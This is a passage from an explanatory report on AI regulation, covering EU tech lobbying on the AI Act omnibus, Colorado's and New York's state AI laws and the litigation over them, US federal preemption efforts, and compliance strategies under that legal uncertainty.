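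MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that AI was the most common lobbying subject in the first half of 2025, and that large technology companies held three lobbying meetings a day. Kroet reports just over one a day with Commission officials, so the higher number probably includes meetings with members of the Parliament. Pisonero Hernández's more recent *Tech giants top lobbying spending* puts spending by large technology companies at €73 million in 2026. The earlier total of €151 million covered the whole industry, so the difference does not show a fall in spending.

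These figures are self-reported and cover lobbying on every EU policy the companies care about. They measure effort and are weak evidence of its effect. Suppose a tenth of the €151 million went on the AI Act, and 1,000 companies each stood to save €970,000 from a change to the text. The campaign would have paid for itself if it raised the chance of that change by 1.6 percentage points, so spending on that scale would be rational even if it rarely decided the outcome.

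Opponents were numerous but had less money. More than 130 civil society groups and trade unions warned of a historic rollback of digital rights, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. The same organisation objected to the appointment of a lead negotiator on the digital omnibus who had worked for Meta and, it says, had not declared that job as a potential conflict of interest. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry dictated shadow roadmap* complained that individual companies accounted for 40% of the meetings held by commissioners' private offices, and business associations for another 29%.

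The final law gave companies some of what they had asked for:

| Request | Result in the AI omnibus |
|---|---|
| Two-year pause for high-risk systems | 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for AI in products |
| Pause for general-purpose models | None |
| At least 12 months between standards and duties | Fixed dates with no link to standards |
| No registration for systems exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration kept, with a shorter form |
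| Use of sensitive data to correct bias in any AI system | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Product laws moved out of the AI Act's direct requirements | Machinery only |

The third row matters most for planning, because companies that pressed for a link to standards got a later date but no protection if the standards are late again.

### Influence or agreement?

A law can resemble a lobbyist's request without the lobbyist having caused it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with papers from technology companies and found many close matches. For example, DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to clarify that coded data is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify people, and the Commission proposed almost exactly that.

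The EU's highest court had also ruled in September 2025 that such data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The Commission could have taken the idea from the judges, the industry or both. The campaigners also selected requests that had succeeded. Judging influence would require knowing how many requests failed, and whether groups that asked for the opposite failed more often. The campaigners made an exception for automated decisions, where they concluded that insurers had mattered more than technology companies, although technology companies would benefit too.

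The postponement itself is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because the standards were late. Suppose a postponement had a 60% chance without lobbying and a 75% chance with it. Of every 75 postponements that followed lobbying, 60 would have happened anyway, so lobbying would have made the difference in one in five. It would then be an unlikely explanation for the postponement, even though a 15-point gain would have been well worth the campaign's cost.

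The machinery exemption is a better candidate for lobbying influence. Machinery was the only product law that moved, and the industry is especially important to Germany, whose chancellor had taken up the cause. A general concern about duplication would not explain why the machinery law moved but the toy law did not. However, the new Machinery Regulation already contained some requirements for safety functions that use machine learning, so the overlap may have been greater there. Influence plausibly explains part of the outcome, as does a decent technical argument.

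According to a court filing quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google said internally that it and other companies had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the ePrivacy Regulation, which has since been abandoned. This is much stronger evidence than a similar public statement would be, because Google was not trying to impress the public. But employees sometimes exaggerate their achievements to their managers, and governments had their own disagreements about the law, which may also have delayed it.

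### What legislators learn from companies

Lobbyists' best defence is that they know things legislators need to know. A member of the Parliament who worked on a law on workplace noise told Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning that he had needed outsiders to explain what different decibel levels meant. The problem is harder with AI law, because few officials have trained a large model or tested a hiring tool, and a government that chairs the Council for six months may have little time to learn. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen, in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, also trace lobbying success to the supply of and demand for information. They conclude that business has no more influence than other interests.

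The defence is strongest for facts that a company knows and others can check, such as whether two laws require the same test. It is weaker for estimates of cost and time, because companies that want a delay have a reason to inflate them. Companies that could be ready in six months are also less likely to write to the Commission to say so.

Legislators can reduce this problem by asking for evidence that is hard to invent, such as an assessor's written quote or a record of work already done. They can also ask the other side, as the member who worked on noise did when he tested his own arguments and the Council's with a group of campaigners whose expertise he trusted. This works only if the other side has experts who can check the claim. In a dispute over how to test a medical AI system, most of the people who can check it work for the manufacturers or for the assessment bodies that manufacturers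 pay.

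## When several legislatures may act: US states and Congress

The EU's AI Act has one set of legislators, but a company's duties under a US state AI law can change or disappear if the state amends the law, a court blocks it, or Congress preempts it with a federal law.

Suppose three threats to a duty each have a 20% chance of removing it within two years. If the threats are independent, the duty has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of surviving. If they would only happen together, as the result of one political shift, the chance is 80%. If each would make the others unnecessary, so that no two ever happen together, it is 40%. A company could therefore estimate each threat correctly and still be wrong by almost 30 percentage points if it multiplies the chances as though the threats were independent.

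### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law. It covered decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and a special session that year only postponed the law's effective date, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

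| Date | What happened | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor signs the original law | February 2026 |
| 2025 special session | Legislators change only the date | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | Court order pauses enforcement | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Governor signs a replacement | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's replacement law went from introduction to signature in 13 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A working group had done the preparatory work before the bill was introduced, so anyone who followed only introduced bills had less than two weeks' warning. State legislatures can move much faster than the EU, but many sit for only part of the year. Colorado's next regular session begins in January 2027, after the new duties start, so the legislature is very unlikely to change the start date again.

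The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a seller of CV-sorting software must tell employers what the tool is for, what kinds of data trained it and where it is unreliable. Employers must tell applicants they use the tool. An employer that rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision. Sellers and employers must keep records for three years.

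A company that had finished its impact assessments for June 2026 no longer legally needed them, but some of its work was still useful. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* still recommends an inventory of AI systems, since an employer can't notify people about a tool it doesn't know it uses. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects companies to use governance frameworks as evidence of reasonable care.

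The signed text of the new law applies its duties to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The legislature's web page gives the effective date as 14 May 2026, which could mislead a company that relies on that date, because only some rule-making powers and a few other provisions started then. Read literally, the signed text also delays the repeal of the old law until 1 January 2027, which would have put the old duties in force from 30 June 2026. This apparent drafting error made little practical difference, because law firms treat the old law as never having started and the state had already agreed not to enforce it.

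### A duty that binds before the state can enforce it

xAI sued to block the original law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The parties agreed on a pause. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), the attorney general may not act on violations of the old law or its replacement until the court has ruled on a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues. The protection covers violations up to 14 days after that ruling, and it isn't limited to xAI.

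xAI must ask for the injunction within 28 days of the state's final rules. Suppose the rules become final on 31 December 2026, xAI uses all 28 days, and the court then takes 37 days, as a Minnesota court did with a similar request. The protection would end on about 20 March 2027.

An employer that ignores the law in January will therefore be breaking it, though the state probably won't be able to punish those violations. Rejected applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, which the order does not affect. LawFuel reports that several law firms advise companies to prepare to comply with the law as written and to assume it will take effect in January as planned. This is sensible because a company that waits for the ruling would have two weeks to prepare.

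The rules were still in draft when the attorney general, Phil Weiser, held a hearing on 26 October. They are due by 1 January, the day the duties start. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months after publication, but the revised draft kept the date, and Weiser's office offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement doesn't bind later decisions. The objection is stronger because Weiser's last term ends in January, so his successor will do most of the enforcing.

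The law's one firmer protection requires the attorney general, until 2030, to give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it was knowing or repeated.

### New York signs one law and enforces another

In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, as Governor Kathy Hochul did with the RAISE Act. In her December 2025 signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026.

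According to the New York State Senate's text, the amendment repeals the article that legislators passed in 2025 and replaces it with a new one.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models | Advanced-model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
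| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new revenue test and lower penalties that bring New York's law close to California's SB 53. Under the amended act, a young laboratory with little revenue and models that are expensive to train will avoid most of the heaviest duties, which it could have faced under the original.

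The bill that passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The final law relies on published safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that this law goes no further in substance than SB 53, which does not ban such deployments.

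Davis Polk gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, the same day as Colorado's law. For RAISE, no court order delays enforcement.

### What judges have decided so far

xAI has asked judges to suspend two other state AI laws and lost both times. One was a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI has appealed. The other was Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI filed its suit nearly three months after the governor signed that law and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. The judge refused largely because of the delay. A company that hopes a court will rescue it has to decide early, just like a company that has to start compliance work.

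Two attempts have produced no injunctions, so the rule of succession gives a 25% chance of one in the next case. Two cases from one plaintiff are weak evidence, and Colorado's law raises different questions. But the Colorado pause should not count as a win in court, because the state agreed to it.

The rewrite has also weakened part of the challenge. The Justice Department argued that the old law denied people equal protection, partly because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. The new law doesn't impose that duty. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's other claims, which include vagueness and interference with interstate commerce. xAI can amend those claims to fit the new text. So a state that amends its law can remove part of a duty and make the rest more likely to survive.

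### Congress and the states

Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed in 2025. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that Congress was considering the first when New York passed the RAISE Act. The Senate then removed the measure from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December, congressional leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

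President Trump then signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but this one set up a litigation task force. The National Law Review describes the Colorado case as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. Federal officials can be slow to notice when states change their laws. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still cited Colorado's original law, two months after the state had replaced it.

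On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the most detailed attempt at a compromise, a House draft bill of nearly 270 pages. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that large developers would also have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the federal government.

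That wording would probably have suspended much of RAISE and SB 53. It would not have affected most of Colorado's law, because it mainly concerns how employers, lenders and others use AI. The question "Will Congress preempt state AI laws?" is therefore too broad for either a hiring-software company or a model developer.

By December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

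| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Overrides state law? |
|---|---|---|
| House draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Yes, on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Not stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Not stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on the pace of progress | Not stronger state laws |

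Trahan appears twice, which suggests that the bargaining position has shifted a long way. None of the proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that aren't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress after the November midterm elections, with at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A preemption bill that mainly frees companies from state rules now needs support from Democrats, who have mostly opposed such a bill. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

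A Democratic bill still needs Republican votes. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, five more than the Democrats have. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that in September, senators of both parties expected three earlier AI bills not to advance. The election makes hearings and new bills almost certain, but a law in 2027 is still less likely than not.

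### Three ways to respond

Waiting for a federal standard is the weakest of the usual strategies. None of the three December proposals would remove stronger state duties, so a company that waited would still have to comply with Colorado's or New York's law afterwards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest. Colorado's penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, and its consumer protection act counts each affected consumer separately, so failing to give 100 consumers an explanation could cost a company $2 million.

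A company can instead vary its product by state. This works for a service it can switch on or off in each state, but hiring is hard to separate that way. Colorado's law protects any job applicant who lives in the state, as well as people seeking opportunities there. A Texas employer that does business in Colorado may therefore owe duties to a Denver resident who applies for a job in Dallas.

A company can avoid most of that sorting by building to the strictest rule, which for a model developer means combining requirements from different states. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). A developer with one published framework, a 72-hour reporting process and an outside auditor would meet the main requirements of all three states.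 Much of that work would also have remained useful under the June House draft.

But laws can also conflict. The Justice Department claimed that Colorado's original law compelled discrimination, so a feature that adjusts scores to satisfy one authority could prompt a claim from another. Building to the strictest rule is safest for notices, records and human review, which rarely violate another law.

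### One design for several states

Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions both apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that their thresholds are "vastly different". Colorado's law covers tools that have more than a trivial influence on a decision, while California's rules cover tools that replace or substantially replace human judgement. Software that ranks CVs for a recruiter may therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules. Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring since January 2026.

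A seller can build one version of its product with the four things Colorado's law requires: a notice, an explanation, an appeal to a trained person who can overturn the result, and a three-year record. The notice also helps meet requirements in California and Illinois, and a California employer that offers a proper human appeal may not have to offer an opt-out. If Colorado's law no longer applied, the explanation and some of the records would lose part of their legal purpose, but the notice and the appeal would not.

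Suppose, for illustration, that this version costs $600,000, that separate versions for the three states cost $300,000 each, and that each state's duties have a 70% chance of being in force in two years.

| | Separate versions | One shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected waste, independent risks | $270,000 | $16,000 |
| Expected waste, with a 15% chance that Congress overrides all three | $270,000 | $93,000 |

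If the risks are independent, the chance that no state's duties survive is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. In the last row, each state's duties still have a 70% chance of surviving, but half of the risk now comes from a single federal law, so the chance that none survive rises to about 15%. The shared version protects the seller well against the loss of any one state's law and much less well against a federal law, but it is still the better choice on these figures.

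Running costs, however, can favor offering reviews only in the states that require them. If an employer rejects 200,000 applicants a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review costs $50, then offering reviews everywhere costs $200,000 a year. If a fifth of the applicants live in states that require reviews, offering them only there costs $40,000 a year. The seller can build the feature once and let each employer decide where to offer it.

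### Promises to the White House

Companies also accept rules that no legislature has passed. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

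A law may later require what the commitments promise. Illinois already requires audits, and the June House draft would have licensed organisations to carry them out, so an auditor hired for the accord could be useful under several sets of rules. A less encouraging precedent is the promise that leading developers made to the Biden White House in July 2023 to test their models before release. An executive order that October required the most advanced developers to share their test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies that had built a testing programme kept its safety benefits, but any reporting system built only for the order lost its purpose after 15 months.

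A voluntary promise can also create liability. Federal law and state consumer protection laws ban deceptive business practices, and a regulator may treat a broken public promise as deception. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements too. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

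From 1 January, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer copies a White House promise into its framework, breaking that promise could become a violation of state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developer could reduce this risk by promising only what its staff can already do, but a vaguer promise would give the public less protection.
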